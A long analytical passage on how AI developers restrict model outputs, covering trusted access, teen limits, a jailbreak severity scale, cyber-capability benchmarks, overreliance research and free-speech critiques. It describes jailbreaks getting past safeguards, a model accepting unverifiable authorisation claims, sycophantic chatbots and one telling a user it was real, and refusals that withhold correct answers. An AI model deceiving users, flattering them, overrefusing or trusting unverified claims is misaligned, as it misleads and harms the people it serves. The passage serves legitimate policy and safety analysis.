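Vetting makes lying harder, because getting through an application takes more effort than inventing an employer in a prompt. But OpenAI says that wider access requires confidence in who is using the model, which systems they are targeting and whether the work is authorised. An identity check establishes only the first of these. A vetted professional could still attack a stranger's network, which is one reason OpenAI pairs its most permissive access with monitoring and limits on approved uses. Someone could also steal a vetted account. Since June 2026, OpenAI has required individual members who use its most permissive models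 to turn on stronger account security designed to resist phishing.

### Teenagers, and limits for everyone

OpenAI restricts teenagers' access by age. In *Why teens deserve access to safe AI*, it argues that keeping them from AI until adulthood would leave them less prepared to use it, much as a ban on search engines would have done for an earlier generation. It also says that access has to come with protections designed for teenagers.

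OpenAI announced on 30 October 2026 that it would make one of these protections much stricter (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks*). ChatGPT would stop giving teenagers practical information about weapons and security systems, even when the question looked harmless and the account showed no sign of violent intent. OpenAI planned to introduce the limit over the following weeks.

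To apply the limit, OpenAI estimates users' ages from signals such as behaviour, keeps checking as new signals arrive, and moves users it believes are under 18 into the teenage version. An adult moved there by mistake can prove their age through an outside company, Persona. This is the reverse of trusted access, because adults start with the fuller version and lose it only if the system classifies them as under 18. A teenager whom the system classifies as an adult keeps the fuller version.

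The same announcement included a limit from which no user can be exempted. ChatGPT will give less detail about past mass attacks and will not reconstruct them, for instance by explaining which weapons an attacker used and how the attacker got them. People can still ask how an attack affected its victims and how to recognise warning signs.

Six months earlier, OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) had described training ChatGPT to distinguish between curiosity, fear, fiction and a real threat. The October rule applies whatever the user's reason for asking, so that distinction no longer matters for the one kind of detail it covers. This is close to the hard limit that Siddiqui and colleagues proposed, but for a subject with more obvious legitimate uses. A historian of terrorism has a good reason to want such details, and the announcement offered no way to qualify for them.

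Uplift can't be the main reason for this limit, because OpenAI will withhold the details even when they are available elsewhere online. OpenAI more likely fears that detailed accounts encourage imitation or feed a fixation on violence. ChatGPT will also be able to end a chat that shows signs of such a fixation. Evidence that similar information exists elsewhere weakens this argument for withholding details less than it weakens the argument for restricting exploits.

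### Google, and developers who release the weights

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all have to decide how serious it is when somebody gets past a safeguard. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and other Glasswing partners are helping Anthropic develop a common scale for the severity of these jailbreaks. The draft scale scores how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others could discover it. These scores combine into a level from 0 to 4.

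Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a serious flaw that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have scored high then, assuming no other tool could find the flaw. Today it would score zero because every scanner detects the flaw. A company that adopts this scale accepts that some jailbreaks will succeed and concentrates on those that give attackers something new.

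Developers of open-weight models, such as Meta, can't rely on fallbacks or trusted access, because anyone who downloads the weights can leave the filters off. They can offer safety tools and hope that people use them. OpenAI, for example, offers gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight model that businesses can use to build their own classifiers. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) provides ready-made rules for that model to apply in products for teenagers.

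Such tools help a business protect its customers, but they don't stop someone who runs the model on their own computer and wants a dangerous answer. To stop that person, developers would have to remove the capability before release, which helps explain why data filtering is common for open-weight models.

### When developers weaken the model itself

Even companies that rely mostly on controlling access sometimes change what a model learns. OpenAI says in *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) that it filters child sexual abuse material out of its training data. This is an easy case for filtering because no customers have a legitimate claim to such output.

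Cybersecurity is harder, and Anthropic has tried two approaches. When it released Opus 4.7, Anthropic disclosed that during training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities, that is, to lower them more than its other abilities. A writer for ITPro could not remember another developer trying to weaken one of its leading models.

The published scores are consistent with a small effect. *Two Red Bars. Read the chart end to end* uses Anthropic's launch chart to compare Opus 4.7 with its predecessor, Opus 4.6. On CyberGym, a test of reproducing known software flaws, Opus 4.7 scored 73.1%, 0.7 percentage points lower than Opus 4.6, while Mythos Preview scored 83.1%. On a difficult programming test, Opus 4.7 scored 10.9 points higher than Opus 4.6. A model that improves that much at programming would normally improve at CyberGym too, so the slight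 fall suggests that something limited its CyberGym score.

But Opus 4.7 also lost 4.4 points on a web search test, and Anthropic had not said it was trying to reduce that ability. Scores can fall between versions for unrelated reasons. To measure the effect of the attempted reduction, the company would have to compare Opus 4.7 with a version trained the same way but without it. Opus 4.7 still reproduces almost three quarters of the flaws it was tested on, so it has clearly not lost that capability.

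Anthropic took a milder approach with Opus 5. It wrote that it had "intentionally avoided training Opus 5 on cyber tasks", as it had with Opus 4.8. Both the launch announcement and the system card confirm this for Opus 5. Unlike with data filtering, Anthropic did not say that it had removed writing about computer security from the pretraining data. The statement means only that the company did not deliberately train the model on cyber tasks.

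Anthropic then tested Opus 5 with its safeguards turned off. In the results below, OSS-Fuzz requires a model to find an unknown flaw in widely used software and exploit it. Firefox 147 and ExploitBench supply known flaws in web browsers and test whether the model can exploit them. CyScenarioBench simulates multi-stage attacks.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz: targets with any success | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
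| OSS-Fuzz: complete exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox 147: complete exploits in 250 attempts | 22 | 131 | 221 |
| ExploitBench: complete exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| CyScenarioBench: challenges solved | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

Opus 5 finds flaws almost as often as Mythos 5 but turns fewer of them into working attacks. Anthropic emphasises this gap, which matters because defenders can often use the location of a flaw without the working exploit that an attacker needs. Less reassuringly, successful Firefox exploits rose from 22 with Opus 4.8 to 131 with Opus 5, even though Anthropic did not train either model on cyber tasks. The company attributes the increase to general gains in ability. This supports the worry, raised in the discussion of Casper's proposal, that a model can learn to attack software from material that isn't about attacks.

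The UK AI Security Institute found an even smaller gap. It tested an early version of Opus 5 on simulated networks and judged its performance similar to that of Mythos 5. On one simulated company network, Opus 5 completed the whole attack in eight of ten attempts. On a better-defended one, which no model has fully solved, it got one step further than any earlier model, though it was less consistent than Mythos 5. These networks had no human defenders responding to the attack, so they are easier to attack than a well-run company's systems. Still, leaving cyber tasks out of the model's training, as Anthropic did, might make no noticeable difference to someone attacking a small business with weak security.

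It is also unclear from these scores how much of the remaining gap comes from that decision, because Mythos 5 is a larger class of model and might be better at exploits anyway. The decision did allow Anthropic to restrict Opus 5 somewhat less. Opus 5 has a version of Fable 5's cyber classifier that lets everyone look for flaws in source code, the form in which programmers write software. The classifier still blocks the search for flaws in finished programs, which attackers are more likely to need because they often lack the source code. Anthropic therefore relied on a classifier even for a model with less cyber training.

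### Why developers prefer control to removal, and what it leaves behind

A company can change a classifier without retraining the main model. To narrow Fable 5's biology block, Anthropic rewrote the rules for what the classifier should catch, asked experts inside and outside the company to comment, prepared new training examples, and retrained the classifier. It then checked that the new version still flagged harmful and dual-use research. If Anthropic had instead filtered that biology out of the pretraining data and later decided it had removed too much, it would have had to train the model on the missing material, and perhaps repeat much of the original training.

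The company can also set the block differently for each model and each customer. Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 both let everyone search source code for flaws, but Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 a wider safety margin because it is better at cyberattacks. Trusted access depends on the same flexibility, since a company can't unlock a skill for a hospital or a security firm if no version of the model has it. The removable weights that Maiwald and colleagues describe might let developers keep one version with the skill and one without it, but for now serving one set of weights behind different filters is simpler.

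Developers also have a commercial interest in keeping a capability, because they can sell it. Customers pay for the capability because it is useful to them, so this commercial interest is no reason to dismiss the developers' argument.

The main weakness of this approach is that the model still has the capability. The ITPro writer observed that hiding a capability behind refusals "is never a guaranteed method" of keeping it from bad actors, and Anthropic concedes that its safeguards are not guaranteed to prevent universal jailbreaks. The protection also takes continuous work. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on its safeguards, and it expects to keep updating the classifiers as people find new ways around them. A developer that had fully removed the capability could do much less of this work.

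Another weakness of trusted access is that it relaxes the classifiers for the people it admits, so more depends on the model's own judgement about whether a task is legitimate. In Anthropic's automated behavioural tests, Mythos 5.1 accepted claims of authorisation it couldn't verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did. Someone who joined the programme under false pretences or took over a member's account would be using the model that accepts such claims more readily.

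## The case for outputs that people trust less

Removal and trusted access mainly address people who want to cause harm. Some critics of chatbots worry more about a user who asks an honest question, gets a wrong answer and believes it. Neither the question nor the answer looks dangerous, so a safety classifier is unlikely to flag the exchange. These critics want developers to change how models present their answers and, in a few professional fields, to stop models from answering at all.

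The argument for outputs that people trust less has three premises: people rely on fluent text more than its accuracy warrants, this overreliance does harm, and developers can reduce it by changing the output. There is strong evidence of overreliance, but the evidence that changing the output helps is mixed, and the results depend a lot on what the developer changes.

### Why people rely on chatbots too much

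Clear writing is a rough sign that the writer knows the subject, because most people struggle to write clearly about things they don't understand. This sign is useless for a language model, which writes just as fluently when it is wrong. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Smyth, 2024), participants who read a model's usual explanations for its answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions overestimated how accurate those answers were. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate.

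People do catch some mistakes. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions, each with an answer from a language model, and let them search the web before deciding. Half the answers were wrong. Participants who saw the answers without marks of uncertainty agreed with 83% of the correct ones and 52% of the wrong ones.

Models add to the problem by seldom expressing doubt. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reviews research on how models describe probability, including a 2023 finding by Harsha and colleagues that models reported 94% confidence on average, regardless of how good their explanations were.

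In *Chatbots Are Not People*, written for the American consumer group Public Citizen, Claypool (2023) argues that companies make chatbots seem human because users then like and trust them more. Claypool borrows the term "counterfeit people" from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, but thinks humanlike design can work even on users who know they are talking to a machine. In the 1960s, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum was disturbed by how quickly people formed a relationship with Eliza, his simple scripted chatbot.

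Akbulut, Weidinger and colleagues (2024) explain in *All Too Human?* that people attribute human qualities to things largely involuntarily, whenever a thing has features that are human-like enough. Developers choose some of these features, such as a name, a voice or a typing indicator. Others come from the training text, in which people describe their own feelings and experiences. Developers can easily remove a name or a picture, but that may not achieve much. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) compared eight designs for an AI agent and found that a human-like writing style made the agent seem more human than a human name or photo did.

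It is less clear that seeming human makes people trust a chatbot. *Personality over Precision* (2025) cites research linking human-likeness to trust and to greater forgiveness of errors, but notes that nobody knows how this leads to overtrust. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) tested the link directly with 2,400 people in six countries. Some participants talked to a plain, factual chatbot, and others to one with a human name, an informal style and warm follow-up questions. People wrote more to the human-like version, but they entrusted about the same number of points to both in a game where they could give the chatbot up to 100. Self-reported trust rose among Brazilians, while one of the human-like designs lowered it among Japanese participants.

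These conversations lasted only a few minutes and covered everyday topics such as food, so the result may not apply to someone who has confided in a chatbot for months. The result still suggests that Claypool's claim is too general. Participants found the human-like version no more competent or intelligent, which may be why they didn't trust it more.

### What harm overreliance does

Some of the harm comes from false statements. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) describes a case in which a tribunal held Air Canada responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website. Courts in several jurisdictions have also punished lawyers for filing AI-generated documents that cited nonexistent authorities.

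Flattery and emotional attachment can do harm even when every factual statement a model makes is correct. In earlier experiments, people became less willing to repair a quarrel after talking to a sycophantic chatbot, one that tends to agree with users even when they are wrong. *AI Chatbots Are Emotionally Deceptive by Design* (Luria, 2025) mentions a cognitively impaired man who died after a fall on his way to meet a chatbot that had told him it was real. Individual cases like this show how serious the harm can be, but they can't establish how common it is.

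People also do worse when they ignore good answers. Blanchard and colleagues cite an experiment in which members of the public used leading models to diagnose a patient and decide what to do. They did worse than the models alone, and no better than people using their ordinary sources. If some of them dismissed correct advice, a warning to trust the model less would have made their results worse.

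### The changes people propose

Claypool wants regulators to restrict human-like avatars, first-person pronouns, emojis and other expressions of emotion. In *The Precautionary Approach to AI*, on the American Philosophical Association's blog, the philosopher Evan Selinger proposes a more flexible rule, that chatbots should have only the human-like qualities they need to do their job and developers should have to justify adding more. Under this rule, ChatGPT can be pleasant to use but shouldn't claim to be anyone's friend. When Selinger asked one of its voices whether they were friends, it replied, "Of course we are!" Luria, who works at the Center for Democracy & Technology, similarly thinks a companion chatbot could offer emotional support without saying "I also feel that way sometimes."

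One objection is that people enjoy films and novels without being harmed by the illusion, and could learn to treat chatbots the same way. Selinger replies that a film has clear boundaries, fixed content and an ending, while a chatbot adapts to each user and the conversation can always continue. This reply is strong for companion chatbots, which people may talk to every day, but it matters less for someone who only asks for a recipe.

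New York has adopted some of these limits for children. A law signed in October 2026 bans a dozen "unsafe" features when a companion chatbot talks to someone under 18, and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026). *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human* (Yanes, 2026) reports that one of these features is pretending to be a friend.

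Others care more about warning people than about making chatbots less human-like. In *We need to tell people ChatGPT will lie to them*, the programmer Simon Willison (2023) wanted to tell new users bluntly that "ChatGPT will lie to you". He conceded that "lie" wrongly implies intent, but thought a message people would understand was worth the inaccuracy. He used language models every day and wanted to help other people use them too, so he didn't intend the warning to drive them away.

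In 2026, New York's legislature almost unanimously passed a milder version of this idea, a bill requiring AI platforms to warn users that information might be inaccurate. Its two sponsors introduced it after Meta's AI invented sexual harassment allegations against several state lawmakers, including them. Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed the bill in November (Campbell, 2026, *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*). She objected to its "inflexible one-size-fits-all approach", which would have put warnings even on artistic work that nobody reads as fact, and thought it might violate free-speech protections.

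Another New York bill, S7263, would keep chatbots out of some professional fields. Its sponsor argues in *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez on her bill to address AI Chatbots* (2026) that a chatbot that poses as a doctor should face the same standard as a person who does. But the bill goes further. It would restrict any "substantive" response that would count as unlicensed practice if a person gave it, as the law firm Perkins Coie explains in *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors*. Users could sue for damages, and companies couldn't avoid liability by telling them that the chatbot isn't human. Bloomberg Government's *New York’s Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026) objects that this leaves courts to guess where information ends and professional practice begins. The objection is serious because a patient who asks what a blood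 test means wants a substantive answer, whether or not the chatbot claims to be a doctor. The bill went to the Senate Rules Committee in June 2026, the last action listed in LegiScan's *NY S07263*.

Researchers have also tested more precise changes, such as marking doubtful words or deleting doubtful statements from the answer.

### Warnings

A general warning is easy to add, and in at least one experiment it worked. Bo, Wan and Anderson, in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), recruited 400 people to answer questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and to estimate quantities. Participants gave an answer, saw a language model's advice, and could then change their answer. The advice was bad half the time. For one group, it ended with a reminder to verify it.

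On the LSAT questions, people who saw the reminder rejected bad advice 56% of the time, compared with 44% for those who saw the advice alone. They also followed good advice slightly more often, 71% of the time compared with 66%, although that difference could be due to chance. The reminder therefore seems to have made people more discerning, not just more suspicious. On the estimation questions, the reminder didn't reliably improve how well people told good advice from bad. The researchers caution that people may learn to ignore a warning they see every day.

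Warnings were less effective against flattery. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to treat the user's actions as justified. Some participants saw a banner throughout the conversation warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. For others, the banner added that such agreement has harmed people's relationships and well-being.

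Both warnings slightly lowered trust in the chatbot, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. Neither reliably changed how right people felt they had been or how willing they were to make amends. The experiment can't rule out a small benefit, but participants who trusted the chatbot less were still about as likely to accept its flattering view of them.

Blanchard and colleagues offer a way to understand such results by distinguishing between doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it. They point out that a person can do any one of these without the others. In their review, general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures tested. For instance, medical students who saw the message "ChatGPT can make mistakes" followed its diagnostic advice about as much as students who didn't. Telling people where a system tends to fail looked more promising, and helped them find errors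 in three kinds of task.

This evidence weakens the case for the warning bill that Hochul vetoed. A uniform notice would have cost companies little, but it probably wouldn't have changed users' behavior much.

### Reminders that a chatbot is not human

Ibrahim and colleagues also tested a banner that read "This chatbot is AI, not human." It had no detectable effect, even on trust. Most users presumably already knew they were talking to an AI, which is also why Luria thinks disclosure is not enough.

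Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that reminding users a chatbot isn't human may harm some of them. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises their opinion paper. People in relationships with chatbots already know that their companion isn't human, and still become attached. Some confide in it because a machine won't judge them or gossip, and confiding tends to deepen attachment. A reminder could therefore strengthen the bond it was meant to weaken. It could also make an isolated person feel more alone and, in the most extreme cases, contribute to suicidal thoughts.

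Laestadius and Campos-Castillo draw on earlier research and have not tested the reminders themselves, so nobody knows how often this happens. They still think reminders can be useful if developers time them carefully. But their argument is a good reason to test frequent reminders on distressed users before requiring them. New York and California already require them. The argument also counts against Claypool's proposal for repeated notices that AI is incapable of emotion or empathy. It is a weaker objection to limits on what a chatbot claims about itself, since a chatbot can avoid saying it loves a distressed user without interrupting them with a reminder.

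### Marks of doubt

A developer can also show how uncertain the model is about a particular answer. Villavicencio and colleagues compared three ways of doing this. One group in their medical experiment saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, another saw a score for each step of the reasoning, and a third saw the uncertain words shaded in red.

None of these displays made people's final answers more accurate. With red shading, people agreed with the model more often (73%, compared with 67% without any marks), and there was no sign that this increase was limited to correct answers. Scores on the reasoning steps led people to check less. They opened links on 32% of questions instead of 56%, and searched the web on 25% instead of 34%. They may have relied on the scores instead of looking things up, which would be a mistake because a model's stated confidence is often too high when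 its answer is wrong.

In Bo and colleagues' study, shading helped people reject bad advice on LSAT questions (62% of the time, compared with 44%), but they also seemed to follow good advice less often (52%, compared with 66%). The second difference could be due to chance, but a simple measure of overreliance would not detect this kind of loss.

Expressing doubt in words has had better results. Smyth found that when researchers reworded a model's explanations to match its internal confidence, people's confidence moved closer to the model's and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Villavicencio and colleagues also cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues (2024), in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal statement of uncertainty did. This complicates Claypool's proposal to restrict first-person pronouns, because a phrase that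 makes a chatbot sound more human may also be one of the better ways to stop people from trusting it too much.

### Deleting or blurring doubtful statements

If a developer knows which statements are doubtful, the model could leave them out. *Hide or Highlight* (Do and Geyer, 2025) tested this with 148 IBM employees, who read ChatGPT's biographies of little-known people. Human annotators had already labelled each statement in these biographies as correct or incorrect, and 43% were incorrect.

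Each participant saw one of five versions. If the move to Paris were wrong in the sentence "He studied architecture before moving to Paris in 1950", for example, the researchers could leave the sentence alone, highlight the doubtful part, highlight the reliable part, replace the doubtful part with a mark of omission, or blur it to something like "moving to another country in the 1950s". To blur an answer, they used a language model to rewrite each incorrect fact more vaguely and recombine the facts into sentences, then corrected the results by hand.

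Participants then judged whether a statement about the person was correct. They could open a Wikipedia article to check. At the end, they rated their trust in the system.

| Version of the answer | Trust, from 1 to 5 | Correct judgements | Opened the article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 3.22 | 78% | 58% |
| Doubtful parts highlighted | 3.23 | 66% | 37% |
| Reliable parts highlighted | 3.31 | 78% | 60% |
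| Doubtful parts deleted | 3.87 | 86% | 59% |
| Doubtful parts blurred | 3.87 | 90% | 56% |

Deleting or blurring the doubtful parts raised trust compared with all three other versions. It also led to more correct judgements than highlighting those parts, but the improvement over the unchanged answer was not statistically significant. Neither were the differences in how often people opened the article.

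The experiment probably makes deletion look better than it would be in practice. A developer doesn't have human annotators to label every fact, and an automatic system would delete some true statements and leave some false ones. The test may also have favoured deletion because participants judged statements taken from the original biographies. Someone whose version lacked a false statement could reject it just because it wasn't there. Do and Geyer don't recommend hiding doubtful content in high-stakes decisions where people need to check the system's work.

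A deletion can also mislead readers, who may assume that what remains is complete. Do and Geyer marked each gap, as most of the six people they interviewed beforehand preferred. A company that left the gaps unmarked could lose its users' trust if they found out.

### When an answer is worth checking

Deleting errors made people trust the system more, which was justified because the remaining text was more accurate. The goal should therefore be calibrated trust rather than lower trust. Trust is calibrated when people rely on an output as much as its reliability warrants.

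Checking an answer is worthwhile when the error rate multiplied by the loss from an error is greater than the effort of checking. If acting on a wrong answer would waste 50 minutes and checking takes 5, it makes sense to check when the error rate is above 10%.

| Error rate | Loss from an error | Expected loss without a check | Cost of a check | Worth checking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 minutes | 10 minutes | 5 minutes | Yes |
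| 4% | 50 minutes | 2 minutes | 5 minutes | No |
| 4% | 1,000 minutes | 40 minutes | 5 minutes | Yes |

Checking a model's output is worthwhile when the error rate exceeds the effort of a check divided by the loss from an error. For a five-minute check, that threshold is 10% if an error wastes 50 minutes and 0.5% if it wastes 1,000. So the same person can sensibly accept a model's suggestion for a spreadsheet formula and check its answer about a drug dose, even if the model is equally reliable on both.

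The rule assumes that a check always finds the error. If checks find only half of the errors, the expected saving in the first row falls from 10 minutes to 5, and checking only breaks even. Checks can easily miss that many when the subject is difficult. One participant in the medical experiment reported verifying answers carefully and feeling very confident in them, but got only half of them right.

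Developers can change the result by making answers quicker to check. If a citation takes the reader straight to the relevant passage and cuts the check to one minute, checking is worthwhile even in the second row. This fits Blanchard and colleagues' conclusion that sources help more reliably than explanations. An explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing without making it easier to check.

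Marking some answers as doubtful helps people choose which ones to check. Suppose a model gets 4 answers in 100 wrong, each uncaught error wastes 50 minutes, and each check takes 5 minutes. Checking all 100 answers would take 500 minutes and save only 200. If the model marks 10 answers as doubtful and 3 of the 4 errors are among them, checking just those takes 50 minutes and saves 150. But if the marks were unrelated to the errors, those 10 checks would save only 20 minutes on average.

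### What changes as models become more accurate

Willison's blunt warning made sense in 2023. When errors are about as common as in the biographies Do and Geyer used, almost any fact that matters is worth checking. As the error rate falls, a warning to doubt every answer wastes more of people's time and leads them to reject more good answers. Bo and colleagues expect that avoiding underreliance may become the priority if AI surpasses human abilities.

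When the stakes are high, answers remain worth checking even as models become more accurate. If a model is wrong 1% of the time and an error would waste 1,000 minutes, the expected loss from not checking is 10 minutes, so a 5-minute check is still worthwhile. This is a reason to give people sources and a quick way to consult a professional about medical or legal answers, but not to refuse to answer, as S7263 would encourage companies to do. A refusal also withholds correct answers, which make up a growing share of the total.

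Specific marks of doubt, by contrast, could become more useful when errors are rare, because people then have little reason to check everything and need help finding the few answers that are likely to be wrong. But the marks have to be accurate, and people have to respond to them by checking. Villavicencio and colleagues' results show that even a plausible display can have the opposite effect, so developers should test both how well the marks predict errors and how people use them.

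A chatbot that claims to be someone's friend could answer every factual question correctly and still encourage a lonely person to depend on it, so better accuracy does little to weaken the case for limiting such claims. That case depends on evidence about attachment and manipulation, which short experiments on trust in factual answers can't provide.

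## The case against restricting what models produce

Removal, trusted access and warnings all take something away from users for the sake of safety. Critics who think users lose too much include civil-liberties lawyers, open-source programmers, human-rights researchers and some people who work on AI safety. Few object to every limit. Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and colleagues (2025), who study chatbots for the think tank The Future of Free Speech, call safeguards against incitement, crime and child abuse images "both natural and necessary". They object to limits that are vague or that restrict much more than the danger warrants.

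Apart from the burden on scientists and security workers, critics mainly object that restrictions interfere with free expression, concentrate power, expand from dangerous material to opinions, and discredit serious safety work. Some of these objections apply to any restriction, but others apply only to limits on opinion, taste or adult content, and give no reason to let a model help with a pathogen.

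### Freedom of expression

American lawyers have developed this argument furthest, and their best version is based on the reader's rights. Corbin Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, argues that the First Amendment protects people's right to receive information, whatever its source. In 1965, for example, the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the post office hold foreign communist propaganda until the addressee returned a card asking for it. Barthold reasons that a right that covers a hostile government's propaganda also covers a chatbot's answers.

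He also draws on a 1959 case about a Los Angeles bookseller convicted over an obscene book in his shop. The Court thought a seller liable for every book on his shelves would stock fewer books, so the public would lose lawful ones too. A developer liable for every answer would have the same reason to block too much. Barthold thinks sweeping bans on expert advice from chatbots are unconstitutional, and New York's S7263 seems to be such a ban.

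The worry is more serious because many companies build their products on the same few models. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) points out that a refusal trained into a model can carry over to every product built on it. An author rejected by one publisher can try another, but someone who switches writing tools may meet the same refusal, and may not know which developer's rules apply.

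This argument is hard to apply to most of the limits described so far, because companies chose them and the First Amendment restrains governments. Civil-liberties groups also make this point. In July 2026, the FTC (2026), the American consumer-protection agency, proposed a policy on what it called the suppression of accuracy in AI. Under the proposal, a developer that steered its model's answers towards undisclosed ideological goals could be liable for deceiving consumers. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) opposed it, as did the ACLU (2026), because they regard a developer's choices about outputs as protected expression, much like a newspaper's choice of articles. The ACLU's examples of such choices include OpenAI's instruction that ChatGPT should not produce erotica or gore.

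If they are right, an adult has no constitutional complaint when ChatGPT refuses to write erotica for them, and a government that ordered OpenAI to write it would violate the First Amendment. According to Reason (2026), the law professor Jess Miers took the same view of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over the rules for Claude. The legal argument is therefore strong against laws that dictate outputs, but it protects a company's filters as firmly as its answers.

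International human-rights standards come closer to what the critics want. In *A New Frontier for an International Right with No Frontiers*, Aswad (2026) argues that the global right to seek and receive information covers AI outputs, and that companies offering general-purpose models should respect it too. Under these standards, a restriction must be clear, serve a legitimate aim such as public health, and go no further than necessary. Users can't sue a company for failing to meet the standards, but they can be used to tell good limits from bad ones.

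Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues applied this test to the published rules of eight AI companies. One of them, xAI, had no rules on hate speech or disinformation. Of the other seven, only Mistral AI said precisely which groups its hate-speech rule protects, and none fully explained which harms justified its limits on disinformation. DeepSeek prohibited content that was "hateful", "offensive" or "vulgar". A ban on offensive content fails the test because nobody can tell in advance what it covers, but a narrowly written ban on detailed help with making pathogens deadlier could pass.

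Some scholars doubt that free-speech law covers chatbots. In *AI outputs are not protected speech* (2024), Peter Salib argues that nobody communicates when a chatbot answers, because the AI has no rights and neither its developer nor its user has thought or endorsed what it produces. Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025) add in *Intentionally Unintentional* that if outputs are not speech, users have no speech right to receive them. Barthold replies that information affects its reader in the same way wherever it came from. Courts have not resolved the question. Lyons (2026) recounts in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* that the first judge to face it was "not prepared" to treat a chatbot's output as speech at that early stage, and that the case then settled.

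The ACLU accepts that governments may regulate what people do with a model, even if its outputs are speech. This includes launching cyberattacks, steering vehicles and deciding whom to hire, so the free-speech argument doesn't cover an AI agent that breaks into a company's network. Written instructions are harder to classify. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and its partners point out that American courts have treated software code as speech. A laboratory protocol is also information, so the argument covers nearly everything a language model writes, at least in principle. But it is much more persuasive for erotica or satire, which mostly risk offending someone, than for a protocol that could help start an epidemic.

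### Concentration of power

Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the AI teaching group fast.ai, worried in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) about how much power safety rules would give to companies. His concern differed from that of free-speech lawyers, who mostly worry about what governments might do to companies. He was responding to a proposal to set safety standards for the most capable models and perhaps to license their developers.

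Howard argued that generative models are general-purpose tools and, like computers or pens, can't be made impossible to misuse. A developer who has to guarantee safety therefore can't release the model itself and can offer only a narrow service based on it. People inside the company keep the full version, which they can study, retrain and use to build better models, so their lead over everyone else grows. Anyone else who wants power then has a strong reason to train or steal a full model. Howard feared a society divided between "haves", such as big companies, governments and organised criminals, and "have-nots" who could use AI only through restricted products.

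Howard's argument was conditional on AI becoming extremely powerful. He thought the proposed rules would do fairly little harm if progress stalled. Models have become much more powerful since 2023, which makes his premise more plausible. Companies have also created the division he described without any licensing law, as Anthropic did with its split between Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's limits on help with building frontier language models are an even closer match, because Howard's main fear was that those with full access would use it to stay ahead.

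In his essay, Howard argued that controlling models is pointless because anyone can copy stolen weights, but also that control would leave power with a few. These claims seem to conflict, but his answer is that leaks don't reach everyone equally. A criminal group or a government might steal a model, but a law-abiding small business or university wouldn't. This is plausible, though it also means that better security would leave fewer groups with access and make those groups more powerful.

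This objection applies most strongly to trusted access, which gives some people more access than others. OpenAI and Anthropic can reply that they admit many outside organisations, and that Anthropic plans to relax its limits on finding software flaws as other models catch up. But the companies still choose whom to admit, and a small security firm that a developer turns down may have to compete with one it accepted.

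A developer can avoid this inequality by leaving a dangerous capability out of every version of a model, so that its own staff don't have the capability either. The inequality would return if the developer used the removable weights that Maiwald and colleagues describe and kept the complete version.

A deeper disagreement is whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. Howard thought it would, because most people want to protect others and would use AI to find and counter threats. That hope is reasonable for software, where one person's fix can protect millions of users, but less convincing for biology, where a single attacker could release a pathogen long before anyone had made and distributed a vaccine.

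Howard wanted governments to regulate how people use AI instead of how developers build it. He proposed holding users liable for harm, requiring disclosure when someone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure, and securing equipment such as benchtop DNA printers. Liability would do little to deter someone who expected to escape detection or die in the attack. Securing the equipment is a better answer, but Howard conceded that it would be a big job. Until then, a temporary restriction on models could protect people without giving anyone a permanent advantage.

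The civil-liberties groups that opposed the FTC's proposal also call concentration in the AI industry "a genuine concern", but they see it as a matter for competition law. Regulators could, for instance, act against a developer that refused a rival access for commercial reasons but claimed the reason was safety. That would address some abuses of trusted access while keeping the most dangerous capabilities restricted. It wouldn't satisfy Howard, who objected to the unequal access itself.

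### Political drift

Limits that developers set to prevent violence or crime may also restrict political opinion. This can happen by accident, because a model trained to refuse harmful requests may wrongly refuse to write a flyer for an illegal protest. It can also happen under government pressure. The civil-liberties groups warned that a future FTC could use the proposed power over "accuracy" to police how models discuss climate science or vaccines.

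The Oversight Board, an independent body that rules on content disputes for Meta's platforms, published the most detailed recent evidence in July 2026. Board member Nic Suzor led the study with two Board staff members, Elsa Meany and Jacob Silver. They tested ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI in March 2026.

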